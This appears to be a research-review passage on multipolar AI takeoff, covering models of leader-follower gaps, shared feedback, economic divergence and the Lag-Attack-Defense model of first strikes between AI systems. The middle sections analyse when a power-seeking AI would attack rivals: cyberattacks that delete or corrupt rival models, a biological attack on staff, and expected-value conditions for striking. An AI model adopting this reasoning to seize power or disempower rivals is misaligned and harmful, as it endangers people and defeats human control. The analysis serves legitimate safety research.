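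The evidence for that guess is patchy, and the savings vary a lot between tests. Small distilled models also lose much of the original's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, while a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Followers would still need to do much of the training in which a model learns by trial and error.

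AI that does research could make copying even more valuable. Suppose a leader uses one model to build a second, and the second to build a third. A follower that gets hold of the third could use it to build a fourth without paying to develop the first two, and might even overtake the leader while spending far less on research.

The leader could respond by keeping its best systems for internal use and selling either weaker systems or only what the best ones produce. It could also limit how much outsiders use a model. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of some of its models, partly so that competitors can't train on it. These measures don't help if someone steals the model itself. A thief gets most of the leader's private ideas at once, which nearly eliminates the lead at that moment. After that, the thief's progress depends on how many copies its own computers can run.

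### A fixed delay on an accelerating curve

Ord doesn't model a leader and a follower, but his equations show what happens to a follower that travels the same path after a fixed delay. Let A_n be a system's capability after n rounds of improvement, f(A_n) the gain from the next round, and T_n the length of round n, which he calls the generation time. Then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

and the first n rounds take T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n.

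A fixed lead in time gives a developer a larger lead in capability when each round of AI improvement is shorter. Suppose the follower is twelve weeks behind and each round improves capability by 25%. If a round takes twelve weeks, the leader is one round ahead and 1.25 times as capable as the follower. If a round takes two weeks, the leader is six rounds ahead and about 3.8 times as capable.

The ratio keeps rising as long as the percentage growth rate does. Capability would become infinite in a finite time only if generation times fell towards zero quickly enough. For example, if generations took two years, then one year, then six months and so on, infinitely many would fit into four years. Ord considers this highly unlikely because every kind of improvement takes some minimum time. He finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases, and each would affect the follower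 differently.

| Phase of the explosion | Capability ratio between a leader and a follower with a fixed delay |
|---|---|
| Steady growth at the speed of human research | Constant |
| Growth speeds up as rounds get shorter | Rises |
| Steady growth at machine speed | Constant, at a much higher level |
| Capability levels off near a limit | Falls towards 1 if both face the same limit |

The second phase can quickly change the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's. Ord gives an example in which capability grows by about 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, so after t months it is proportional to e^(0.05t²). With a three-month lead, the ratio is about 1.6 at month 3, 3.9 at month 6, and 23 at month 12.

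In the last phase, when progress levels off, a surviving follower could catch up completely. But different developers' systems might level off at different levels of capability, because an intelligence explosion could end at the limits of a particular design or its training data, long before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself.

Ord's analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate current generation times. He proposes requiring leading companies to report them. He also warns that intelligence has no natural scale. Chess programs, for instance, improve roughly linearly in the usual ratings but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. An eightfold advantage on one scale might look minor on another. Measuring a lead in clock time avoids this problem, since it only requires knowing when each developer reaches the same level.

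### Feedback shared between laboratories

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models what happens when one laboratory's improvements also make others more productive. For a single laboratory, he writes

dx/dt = r · f(x) · e^Φ

Here x is research capability, r is the basic rate of research, and f(x) falls as progress gets harder. Φ is the boost from AI. It depends on how capable the laboratory's AI was a short time earlier, because improvements take time to reach the next system.

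Whether a small improvement leads to larger ones depends on

R = χa / σ

where a is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If it is below 1, the effect fades. More money or computing power speeds up research in this model but does not by itself move R across the threshold.

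With several laboratories, Burtsev replaces R with a table of numbers, K. The entry K_ij measures how much an improvement at laboratory j later helps laboratory i. The largest eigenvalue of K is roughly the factor by which improvements across the network grow in each cycle, so the network amplifies improvements if this eigenvalue is above 1. It can be above 1 even if no laboratory could sustain an explosion alone.

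In a simplified model with equal time steps, two laboratories each carry 0.8 of an improvement's effect into their own next cycle and pass 0.3 to the other. Alone, each laboratory has only the 0.8, which is below 1. Laboratory A starts with an improvement worth 1 unit.

| Cycle | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
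| 2 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.21 | 0.25 |

The total grows by 10% a cycle while the gap halves. Because x is measured on a logarithmic scale, a smaller gap means a smaller ratio between the two laboratories' capabilities. An explosion can bring developers closer together if enough of the feedback passes between them. If each unit of improvement instead led to 1.1 units at the same laboratory and none at the other, both the total and the gap would grow by 10% a cycle.

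Burtsev simulates three kinds of competition. In the closed scenario, laboratories share little, and the leader is right at the threshold on its own. In the open scenario, each laboratory is below the threshold, but they share a lot. In the global scenario, rival blocs put in extra effort but share unevenly and slowly.

| Scenario | Research effort | Delay before an improvement feeds back | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence |
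|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 6.1 years |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 4.5 years |

The open scenario has the shortest takeoff despite having the least research effort. In the closed scenario, the gap between the laboratories gradually widens. This supports the idea that sharing can speed up a takeoff and keep it multipolar, but the scenarios differ in several ways, so they don't isolate the effect of sharing.

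None of the three is a fast takeoff either. Burtsev's model can produce one when feedback is very strong, with an interval of just over five months, but he ran that case for only a single developer. The scenario numbers are illustrative. He set the basic rate of research so that human-level AI would arrive around 2050 without any feedback, in line with expert surveys, and chose half a year as a plausible standard delay. No one has directly measured the strength of the feedback, how quickly research gets harder as he defines it, or how much laboratories benefit from one another. The thresholds for human-level AI and superintelligence are arbitrary points on his scale.

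### When rival blocs converge or separate

The 2026 post *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which introduces a RAND study of the same name, notes that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded. But it adds that similar AI capabilities do not guarantee similar economic outcomes. Developers with similar systems could therefore still end up with very different amounts of power.

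The study itself, Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, simulates a leading bloc and a following one. He tracks the gaps between them in technology (Δx), deployment (Δz), hardware (Δh) and income (Δy), all on a logarithmic scale. Once the leader's initial head start fades, the gaps change as follows:

dΔx/dt = λ_x Δx + β min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = λ_z Δz + ρ Δx − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = λ_h Δh + μ Δy

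A negative λ means that a gap tends to close, for example because the follower copies the leader's technology. At λ = −0.14, half the gap closes in about five years. The other terms link the gaps. The leader learns how to improve its technology from wider deployment (β), better technology encourages wider deployment (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If the leader doesn't have enough hardware, deployment slows (τ).

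When hardware is plentiful, the blocs converge if λ_x + λ_z is negative and λ_x λ_z is greater than βρ. Suppose λ_x and λ_z are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the blocs converge. If β and ρ are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the gap grows, even though the leader's technology keeps leaking to the follower and there is no intelligence explosion.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations covering 20 years each. He varied the length of the head start and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

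| Head start | Investment response | Blocs converge | Gap grows, but income ratio stays below 100 | Leader reaches 100 times the follower's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme inequality more likely but hardly changed the share of runs in which the blocs converged. In this model, the feedback between the gaps determines whether the follower catches up, and the head start mainly affects how far apart the blocs get if the follower doesn't.

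Roughly 80% of runs diverged, but this figure should not be read as a forecast, because most of the divergence comes from the range Sytsma chose for λ_x. He drew λ_x evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 63% of the draws were positive. A positive λ_x makes the technology gap self-reinforcing, which is enough to make the blocs diverge. Among the negative draws, in which the technology gap tends to close, more than half of the runs converged.

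He derived the top of that range by assuming that only the leader automates AI research, so it is a poor guide to a fast multipolar takeoff, in which several developers do so at about the same time. Yet 96% of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold income gap had a positive λ_x. In 80 of the 82 runs that did not, the leader pulled away by reinvesting its income in hardware.

The type of feedback also affects whether the follower can recover. Sytsma tested a package of measures that restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its hardware expansion, starting when the leader is five times as rich as the follower. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the cases with a negative λ_x, but only 6% of those with a positive one.

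The model's inputs range from well-measured quantities to guesses.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Capital's share of income, depreciation of capital | Standard economic measurements |
| How quickly technology, deployment and hardware gaps close | Analogies with older research, smartphone adoption, and construction times for chip factories and data centres |
| Self-reinforcing technology lead | Estimates of software progress, combined with assumed values for how much of it stays with the leader |
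| Investment of extra income in hardware | Current cloud spending at the low end, wartime-style mobilisation at the high end |
| Effects of deployment on technology and of technology on deployment | No historical precedent, so anything from 0 to 1 |
| Size of the head start, strength of hardware limits, productivity of AI workers | Wide ranges chosen to explore possibilities |

The simulations also treat these inputs as constant over 20 years. If followers tried harder as the gap widened, fewer runs would diverge, and some runaway gaps would stop growing but remain large. Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that everyone can control their AI systems.

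His model is better suited to the years after a fast takeoff than to the takeoff itself. Data centres take between 15 months and five and a half years to build, so the hardware loop can have little effect in three months. Even at the highest λ_x in the simulations, self-reinforcement would widen the technology gap by only about 13% in that time. In runs with this kind of self-reinforcement, the leader took about ten years on average to become a hundred times as rich as the follower. Two blocs could therefore have similar systems at the end of a fast takeoff and still diverge economically over the following decade.

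## The Lag-Attack-Defense model of a first strike between AI systems

A lead is most useful to an AI system that can use it to disable its rivals. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models when the first powerful system could do this before a second one had defended itself. They wrote the draft for a fellowship and posted it for comments, and they don't appear to have published a later version. The Center for AI Safety's *Simon Goldstein* page lists the paper without a journal, although it gives one for another paper by the same pair. In June 2026, neither philosopher's list of work on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, included the paper.

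The model covers AI systems that plan ahead and seek power. Such a system would benefit from removing any rival that could interfere with its goals, so it has a motive to attack as soon as it can. A second system that expects this has a motive to prepare a defence before the attack comes.

### Why takeoff time cancels out

The model has four durations.

| Duration | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Takeoff time (TT) | From a system's creation until it is acting freely on its own goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence |
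| Lag time (LT) | From the start of the leader's takeoff to the start of the follower's |
| Attack time (AT) | How long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack |
| Defence time (DT) | How long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence |

"Takeoff" has a narrower meaning in this model than usual, because it can end before a system is far beyond human ability. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no finished defence, and it always fails against a rival that has one.

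Start the clock when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader can attack at TT + AT at the earliest. The follower starts LT later, so it finishes its defence at LT + TT + DT. The leader wins outright if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides, which leaves

AT < LT + DT

If the other three durations stay fixed, a two-day takeoff and a two-year takeoff have the same result. This contradicts the old view that the speed of a takeoff itself favours a single winner.

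The cancellation depends on both takeoffs being equally long. If safety precautions add three weeks to the leader's takeoff, the lag between leader and follower shrinks by three weeks. A follower that takes off faster by copying the leader also shortens the lag.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also start from a simple contest between two systems that both know which is ahead and can't bargain. The leader attacks as soon as possible, the follower defends as soon as possible, and there is only one round.

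### Two ways to estimate the odds

A single winner is certain in this model if defence takes longer than attack, because the leader would win even with no lag. It is also certain if the lag is longer than the attack time, because the leader strikes before the follower's takeoff ends. Several systems can survive only if attack time is the longest of the three, and even then they might not. If an attack takes 10 days, a follower with a lag of 3 days and a defence time of 2 days survives, but one with a lag of 6 days and a defence time of 5 days doesn't.

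Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate this with someone who expects a lag of months, attack and defence times of days, and a defence that takes about half as long as an attack. That person might assign these probabilities to the six possible orderings:

| Ordering, longest first | Probability | Single winner? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
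| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Possibly |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Possibly |

The probabilities of the four certain cases add up to 0.92, so the chance of a single winner is at least 0.92. Nearly all of that comes from the assumption that the lag lasts months.

A more exact method is to model each duration as a normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation (SD), and calculate the probability that LT + DT − AT is above zero.

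| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 60, SD 3 | Mean 6, SD 1 | Mean 3, SD 1 | About 1 |
| Mean 15, SD 3 | Mean 30, SD 3 | Mean 3, SD 1 | About 0.003 |

In the second case, the average of LT + DT − AT is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12. The three standard deviations combine to √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4, so a single winner would emerge only if the result were at least 2.75 standard deviations above average. These examples assume very little uncertainty about the durations. If every standard deviation in the second case were three times as large, the chance of a single winner would rise from 0.3% to about 18%.

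Nobody knows the real durations, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that both conditions that guarantee a single winner are fairly likely. For the lag, they note that more projects would narrow the gaps between competitors, while unpredictable jumps in capability would widen them. For attack and defence, they rely on research into how easy it is to attack compared with defending, known as the offence-defence balance. Most of the work they cite finds that attackers have the advantage in computer security, at least when neither side spends much.

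Suppose a system has 100 security flaws, all equally hard to find. If attacker and defender each find one, there is a 99% chance that the defender hasn't fixed the flaw the attacker found. If each finds 99, there is still a 99% chance that the attacker has found the one the defender missed. The attacker's advantage disappears only when the defender finds them all. This is consistent with Garfinkel and Dafoe's suggestion that the balance may shift towards defence as both sides invest more. Some real flaws are also easier to find than others, so both sides tend to find the same ones first, which helps the defender.

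In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the AI researcher Millidge (2026) thinks computer security generally favours defence, especially once AI systems work as security engineers. But he suspects that a full superintelligence would be very good at cyberattacks. Developers could fix security flaws before their systems take off. If they finished early enough, the lag would not matter, because the follower would already have its defence when the leader attacked.

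### How speed still favours the leader

Takeoff time cancels out only if the lag, attack and defence times stay the same, and whatever makes a takeoff fast would probably also speed up attacks and defences. Suppose, in a hypothetical case that isn't in the draft, that the lag is 1 week, an attack takes 6 weeks and a defence takes 2. Counting from the end of the leader's takeoff, the follower is safe after 3 weeks and the attack comes after 6, so both systems survive. If both systems then work ten times as fast but the lag stays at 1 week, the attack comes after 0.6 weeks and the follower isn't safe until 1.2 weeks.

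| Case | Attack ready after | Follower safe after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed, lag of 1 week | 6 weeks | 1 + 2 = 3 weeks | Both survive |
| Ten times as fast, lag of 1 week | 0.6 weeks | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 weeks | Single winner |
| Ten times as fast, lag of 0.1 weeks | 0.6 weeks | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 weeks | Both survive |

If attack and defence both become s times as fast, the leader wins when s is greater than (AT − DT) / LT. In this example the threshold is (6 − 2) / 1 = 4, so any speed-up of more than four times produces a single winner. Acceleration therefore favours a single winner unless the lag shrinks too, as it would if followers also caught up more quickly.

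Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the same effect in reverse when they suggest limiting the resources available to AI systems. In their example, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50, and the lag is 51, so the leader's attack succeeds one unit before the follower's defence would be ready at 101. If scarce resources make attack and defence take 50% longer while the lag stays the same, the follower's defence is ready at 126, before the attack finishes at 150.

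Some attacks would be hard to speed up tenfold. Millidge considers a cyberattack the most obvious fast attack, since an intruder could delete a rival's models or secretly corrupt its code. He thinks a biological attack on a rival's staff might take weeks to months. Winning political power or buying up the world's computing power would probably take too long if the leader were only months ahead.

Acceleration could also help the leader by widening the capability gap. The basic model leaves this out, since success depends only on who finishes first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest replacing the fixed result with a probability such as

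C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that leader and follower spend on the conflict, and m sets how much an advantage counts. If m is 2, a leader with 1.5 times the follower's resources wins 69% of the time, and one with 8 times the resources wins 98%. If capability works in the same way, the shape of the takeoff matters again. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) also assumes that no attack is certain to do damage. Agents in that model can strike a rival they have located, collaborate with it, or do neither, and they care about how long they can expect to keep the ability to make decisions.

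### Deciding whether to attack

In a second version of the model, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let each system choose the action with the highest expected value. Let p be the leader's estimate of its chance of success, and let W, F and N be the values it places on winning, on failing and on not attacking. The leader attacks if

pW + (1 − p)F > N

or equivalently if p is greater than (N − F) / (W − F). Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect W to be far higher than N, because a surviving rival might interfere with the leader's plans or overtake it and attack. They expect F to be somewhat lower than N, because a failed attack wastes resources and could bring sanctions or retaliation.

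Suppose W is 100 and N is 40. If F is 30, the leader attacks if it thinks its chance of success is above 14%. If F is −200, the chance must be above 80%. A leader that puts its chance at 92%, as in the earlier example, would attack unless F were −650 or lower. If failure is no worse than not attacking, the leader attacks if it sees any chance of success.

The follower's choice is easier. A defence with even a small chance of being ready in time is usually worth building, because the alternative could be permanent defeat. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will almost always attack and followers will almost always defend unless failed attacks carry a substantial penalty. They suggest increasing this penalty, for example by encouraging AI systems to depend on one another for trade. Another option is to build systems that place little value on the distant future, so that ruling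 alone is worth little more to them than sharing power.

A penalty deters an attack only if somebody can impose it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which the prize has to be worth at least

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

for a first strike to pay. Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from nuclear war, and I is a cost the attacker pays either way. More destructive weapons raise D, and so raise the bar for striking first. In the AI race, according to the paper, there is no credible threat of retaliation, because the first developer to get AGI that does what it wants will dominate everyone else completely.

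But that assumes the leader has already won. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, an attack fails only if the target has finished its defence, in which case the target survives and can retaliate. The nuclear comparison therefore fails when the lag is long or attacks are quick, and holds up better when rivals are close and defence is easy.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let either system attack or defend. A follower's attack succeeds only if LT + AT is less than DT, so the follower has to make up the lag, and the leader may strike first. They therefore expect followers to avoid attacking. They also expect leaders to prefer attack to defence, since a failed attack and a successful defence both end in a long hostile standoff. The argument about leaders is less convincing if failed attacks bring heavy retaliation, because a leader whose attack failed would then much rather have defended.

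All of these versions rule out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a follower gains nothing from making concessions to a leader that could attack later anyway. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein also identifies commitment problems and the difficulty of measuring what AI systems can do as likely obstacles to peace between AI and people.

### Uncertainty about who leads, and more than two systems

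A system may not know whether it is ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of a system that is sure the gap is six months but only 50% confident that it leads. This uncertainty gives it less reason to attack, since an attack is much more likely to fail if it is behind, and more reason to defend, since a rival may be ahead and about to attack. They therefore suggest keeping AI systems uncertain about their rivals' abilities and about their own position.

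Political scientists often say the opposite, that secrecy about strength causes wars. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that information prevents wars mainly by helping the two sides reach a bargain, which they assume AI systems can't do. If AI systems could bargain, secrecy could do harm.

The argument also holds only if a late defence has a reasonable chance of working. Suppose an attack takes one month, a defence takes two, and one system is six months ahead of the other. If the leader attacks, the attack lands seven months before the other system's defence is ready, so defending is useless for the system that is behind. For the leader, attacking wins, while defending only lets it survive. A system that doesn't know whether it leads therefore has little reason to defend, unless it thinks a leading rival would hold back.

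Additional systems make victory harder, because the attacker has to beat every rival to be the only power left. If it had an independent 92% chance of beating each rival, it would have a 72% chance of beating all of four rivals and a 47% chance of beating all of nine. It would also have to divide its resources. Suppose an attack on one rival takes 6 days, the lag is 10 days and a defence takes 2. The attacker beats a single rival, because 6 days is less than the 12 days of lag and defence combined. If attacking three rivals at once takes three times as long, it needs 18 days and beats none of them.

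More rivals also mean more possible attackers, so each system has more reason to defend itself. The effect is strongest if the systems are built differently and have different weaknesses. If they all run similar software, an attacker could defeat them all through one flaw, and the chances above could no longer be multiplied together.

In the model, any outcome short of total victory is multipolar. A system that destroyed eight of its nine rivals would still leave a multipolar world, even though people might not have survived the fighting.

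### Whether several systems are safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want to prevent a single winner because they tentatively think people are safer with several powerful systems. In their example, each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, so a single dominant system would have about a 10% chance of being safe. In a large population, about 10% of systems would be aligned and could advocate for people. Even if most systems are misaligned, people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

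The argument works best when there are many systems, but a fast multipolar takeoff might involve only a few. If each system independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 27% with three systems and 65% with ten. Even with ten, one aligned system may not be enough to protect anyone.

The answer depends on how many aligned systems people need to survive. Each hypothetical case below has ten systems, and people survive if enough of them are aligned and no war between them kills everyone. The last column gives the probability of such a war above which a single dominant system, which has a 10% chance of being aligned, is safer.

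| Assumption | Chance that enough systems are aligned | Single system is safer if the chance of a deadly war is above |
|---|---|---|
| One aligned system is enough | 65% | 85% |
| Two are needed | 26% | 62% |
| Three are needed | 7% | Safer even without a war |
| One is enough, but all ten are aligned or misaligned together | 10% | 0% |

In the last row, the systems' failures are perfectly correlated. A reader of the draft thought developers would tend to succeed or fail together, so exactly one friendly system out of ten was an improbable result. On this view, a 10% chance of alignment means a 10% chance that current methods work for every developer, so ten systems built with those methods would be no safer than one.

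Correlation is a particular problem for fast multipolar takeoffs, because followers often stay close by copying the leader's methods, training on its outputs or stealing its models. The resulting systems could share both a hidden fault in their goals and security flaws that let one attack defeat them all. If the correlation were partial, with a 50% chance that the ten systems are either all aligned or all misaligned and a 50% chance that they are independent, the chance of at least one aligned system would be about 38%.

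More variety would reduce both kinds of shared failure. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that variety could make alignment harder, since developers couldn't use the same method on every system. They also doubt that adding more AI projects would make people safer overall, because more projects would make it harder to agree not to build dangerous systems, or to find and disable them.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein raise the other main objection themselves, which is that people could die as bystanders in a long, inconclusive war even if many of the systems were aligned. They accept that if such wars are likely enough, gambling once on a single system might be safer. The model can't settle this, because the same defences that prevent a quick victory could also prolong the fighting.

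Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the simpler test of whether nearly all people permanently lose power. Many misaligned systems of similar ability could cause that while competing and making deals with one another. The number of systems matters to people only if at least some systems have a reason to look after human interests.

### How long several powers could last

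The Lag-Attack-Defense model covers only the first round, so a multipolar result means that nobody has won yet. Ben Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* (about 2016) points out that a world with several powers can turn into one with a single power (a "singleton"), but a singleton would have the means and the motive to stop any rival from emerging. A multipolar order with a constant 1% chance of collapsing each year would have a 63% chance of collapsing within a century. It could last indefinitely only if the risk kept falling.

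Hoffman argues that human powers often leave weaker ones alone because conquest is expensive and destroys much of what makes the loser valuable, including its people's skills. An AI system, however, could copy itself onto captured computers and use them as well as their previous owner did. A weaker system that specialised in attack might defeat a stronger one that had neglected its defences. But several systems could cooperate to punish aggressors, and a victim could make its software useless to a conqueror.

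Hoffman assumes that a singleton would be permanent, which is plausible. Millidge notes that large human organisations suffer from internal conflict and poor communication, and expects an AI system to have much less trouble with either. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on *Paths to singleton*, would also count as a singleton a world in which systems with different goals cooperate so closely that they act as one. Hoffman agreed that the boundary is blurry. A singleton might therefore form peacefully, without conquest, and might even preserve some of the protection that several systems had offered.

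Millidge makes the best case for a lasting balance of power. He draws an analogy with strategy games such as Civilization, in which the largest empire tends to keep growing until nobody can stop it. Human players anticipate this and form alliances against the leader. He expects AI systems to do the same, which could produce a stable group of powers even if none of them is aligned with the others. He also thinks a leader would struggle to get far ahead of its rivals, because training a new model takes months and greater intelligence probably brings diminishing returns.

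He thinks the main benefit for people is the chance to learn from mistakes. In a world of many systems, developers can study the first failures and do better with the next, whereas a misaligned singleton can't be replaced. Aligned systems could keep a few dangerous ones in check, much as societies do with criminals, if enough systems are aligned and defence is at least as easy as attack. Losing a race by a few months would also matter less, so developers would have less reason to neglect safety.

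He doesn't claim that this world would be safe. Competition could favour systems that spend nothing on people's welfare, so even a population of systems that starts out aligned might drift away from human interests. In the games he describes, alliances usually settle into two evenly matched blocs that fight until the end, and people could be bystanders in that kind of war. Defences that stop a misaligned system from seizing power would also stop an aligned one from removing its misaligned rivals.

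Millidge's argument is also weaker for a fast takeoff. He expects that alliances can restrain the leader for a fairly long time unless growth is extremely fast. Suppose a leader has three equal rivals whose strengths add up. If the leader is 1.5 times as capable as each rival, any two can hold it back. If capability doubles every month and the leader is three months ahead, it is eight times as capable as each rival, and all three together are too weak.

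## The Flash War scenario and the causes of conflict between AI systems

Two countries that only want to deter each other could destroy each other by accident, as in the Flash War, one of the fast stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Each country develops AI to monitor foreign arsenals, such as nuclear missiles or fleets of autonomous weapons, and hopes to discourage an attack by showing that it would notice one and hit back.

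Critch describes two versions of the scenario. In the first, each country sets its system to respond to any perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. Country A's system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In the second, teams of people watch the system's output, and their governments have publicly ordered them to retaliate with everything if the system reports an attack. Country A's system again malfunctions and misinforms one of the teams, and the war that follows kills everyone.

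The people in the second version could prevent the war only if they could tell a false warning from a real one, but they have only the machine's report. If each country's system has a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of war within 20 years is 33% with fully automatic retaliation. Staff who catch half of the false alarms reduce it to 18%, and staff who catch 95% reduce it to 2%. To catch that many, they would need evidence from another source, time to check it, and permission to disobey. The public order deliberately removes that permission, because a threat deters less if the enemy thinks an officer might hesitate.

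### The malfunction and the threat

The Flash War starts with a malfunction that produces a false report, and Critch accepts that more reliable detection would make it less likely. The false report leads to catastrophe because the two countries, which deeply distrust each other and have no way to de-escalate, both have a standing policy of answering a major threat with a bigger one. Without that policy, the same malfunction might lead only to a diplomatic dispute.

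No AI system in the scenario seeks power. Once Country A attacks, Country B's system would be right to report it, and Country B's government asked for retaliation. Aligning both systems with their governments would therefore remove only the danger that comes from the technical fault. The rest comes from the threats that keep both countries in contention, which kill everyone when they are carried out.

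Critch thinks extinction might be more likely in a flash war than in a slow one, because a slower war gives people more chances to make peace. But he doesn't consider slow wars safe, because two sides could keep reluctantly building more autonomous weapons to hunt each other's citizens and leaders until nobody was left.

### Why fighting is a puzzle

The story assumes that the two countries distrust each other. This distrust is harder to explain than it seems, because war wastes resources that the two sides could have shared.

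*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) considers agents whose goals are neither identical nor completely opposed. It defines conflict between them as any outcome that leaves room to make at least one agent better off without making another worse off. The definition covers wars and lawsuits, but also overfished lakes and countries that compete by weakening their laws.

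Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states would ever go to war. Suppose two equally strong sides want a prize worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. Each has a 0.5 chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.4 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each more than 0.4. Acceptable splits therefore give each side between 0.4 and 0.6, and the width of this range is always the sum of the two sides' costs.

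An explanation of war has to show why the sides can't reach a deal they both prefer to fighting. It isn't enough that a state expects to gain more than it loses, or that no world government stops it, because such a deal could still be available. Fearon found three possible reasons why states fail to reach one.

The first cause is private information. If one side thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning, it won't accept less than 0.6. If the other side puts that chance at only 0.4, it won't offer more than 0.5. Telling each other the truth may not help, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength. In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims, and Japan would have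 spoiled its war plan by explaining it.

AI could make this problem worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that satellites can photograph a data centre but can't reveal which algorithms run inside it. If companies keep their best models for internal use, outsiders will know even less about what those companies can do, though a well-placed spy would narrow the gap.

The second candidate is an inability to commit. Both sides may know exactly how strong they are and agree on a fair split, yet one of them will have a reason to break the agreement later. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings usually encourage cooperation because each side can punish cheating later, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

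Countries are in the gunslingers' position if striking first greatly improves their odds. Suppose that whichever side attacks first has a 0.7 chance of winning, and that war does each side damage worth 0.1 of the prize. Each side would need at least 0.6 of the prize to give up the chance to attack, and those two shares add up to more than the whole prize. In general, no split is stable if the difference between a side's odds when it attacks and when it defends exceeds the combined damage to both sides. A leader that can finish its attack before its rival's defence is ready has an extreme version of this advantage. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, European leaders believed strongly in attacking first but didn't think that one side would inevitably attack. A smaller advantage still narrows the range of workable deals, which makes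 other problems harder to solve.

The third possible cause of conflict is a prize that nobody can divide. A throne is one example, and control of the world after a takeoff might seem to be another. Fearon found this explanation the least convincing, since states can usually add side payments or take turns.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that indivisibility isn't a separate explanation for war. If the two equal sides can't split the prize, they could toss a coin for it, and each would expect 0.5 instead of the 0.4 it gets from war. But it's hard to get the loser to accept the result when it still has an army, which is another commitment problem.

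Powell also thought that political scientists had relied too much on private information to explain war. Rivals learn about each other as they fight, so ignorance is a poor explanation for civil wars that last a decade. Better information sometimes leads to war. Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. AI systems that were very good at judging a rival's strength would therefore avoid some wars but not others.

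He added that the cost of staying armed can also cause war. Suppose two equal powers each receive half of an annual income of 1 and spend 0.2 on deterring the other, which leaves each with 0.3 a year. If a war would destroy a fifth of the income and leave the winner with the rest, each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year from fighting. War is then better for each side than an expensive peace, even if neither side's strength is changing. Several AI powers that had to keep investing in defence could face the same choice.

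### What AI could change

AI systems could remove some of these obstacles. Hammond and colleagues suggest that they could search through far more possible compromises than human negotiators, act as mediators, and check whether each side is keeping an agreement. Reliable systems might also make fewer errors of judgement in a crisis, because they can process a lot of information quickly and accurately estimate their own uncertainty. They may be able to make binding commitments that people can't, for example by letting others inspect how they work. The rival systems in *AI 2027* reach a deal, but most research on such commitments is still theoretical.

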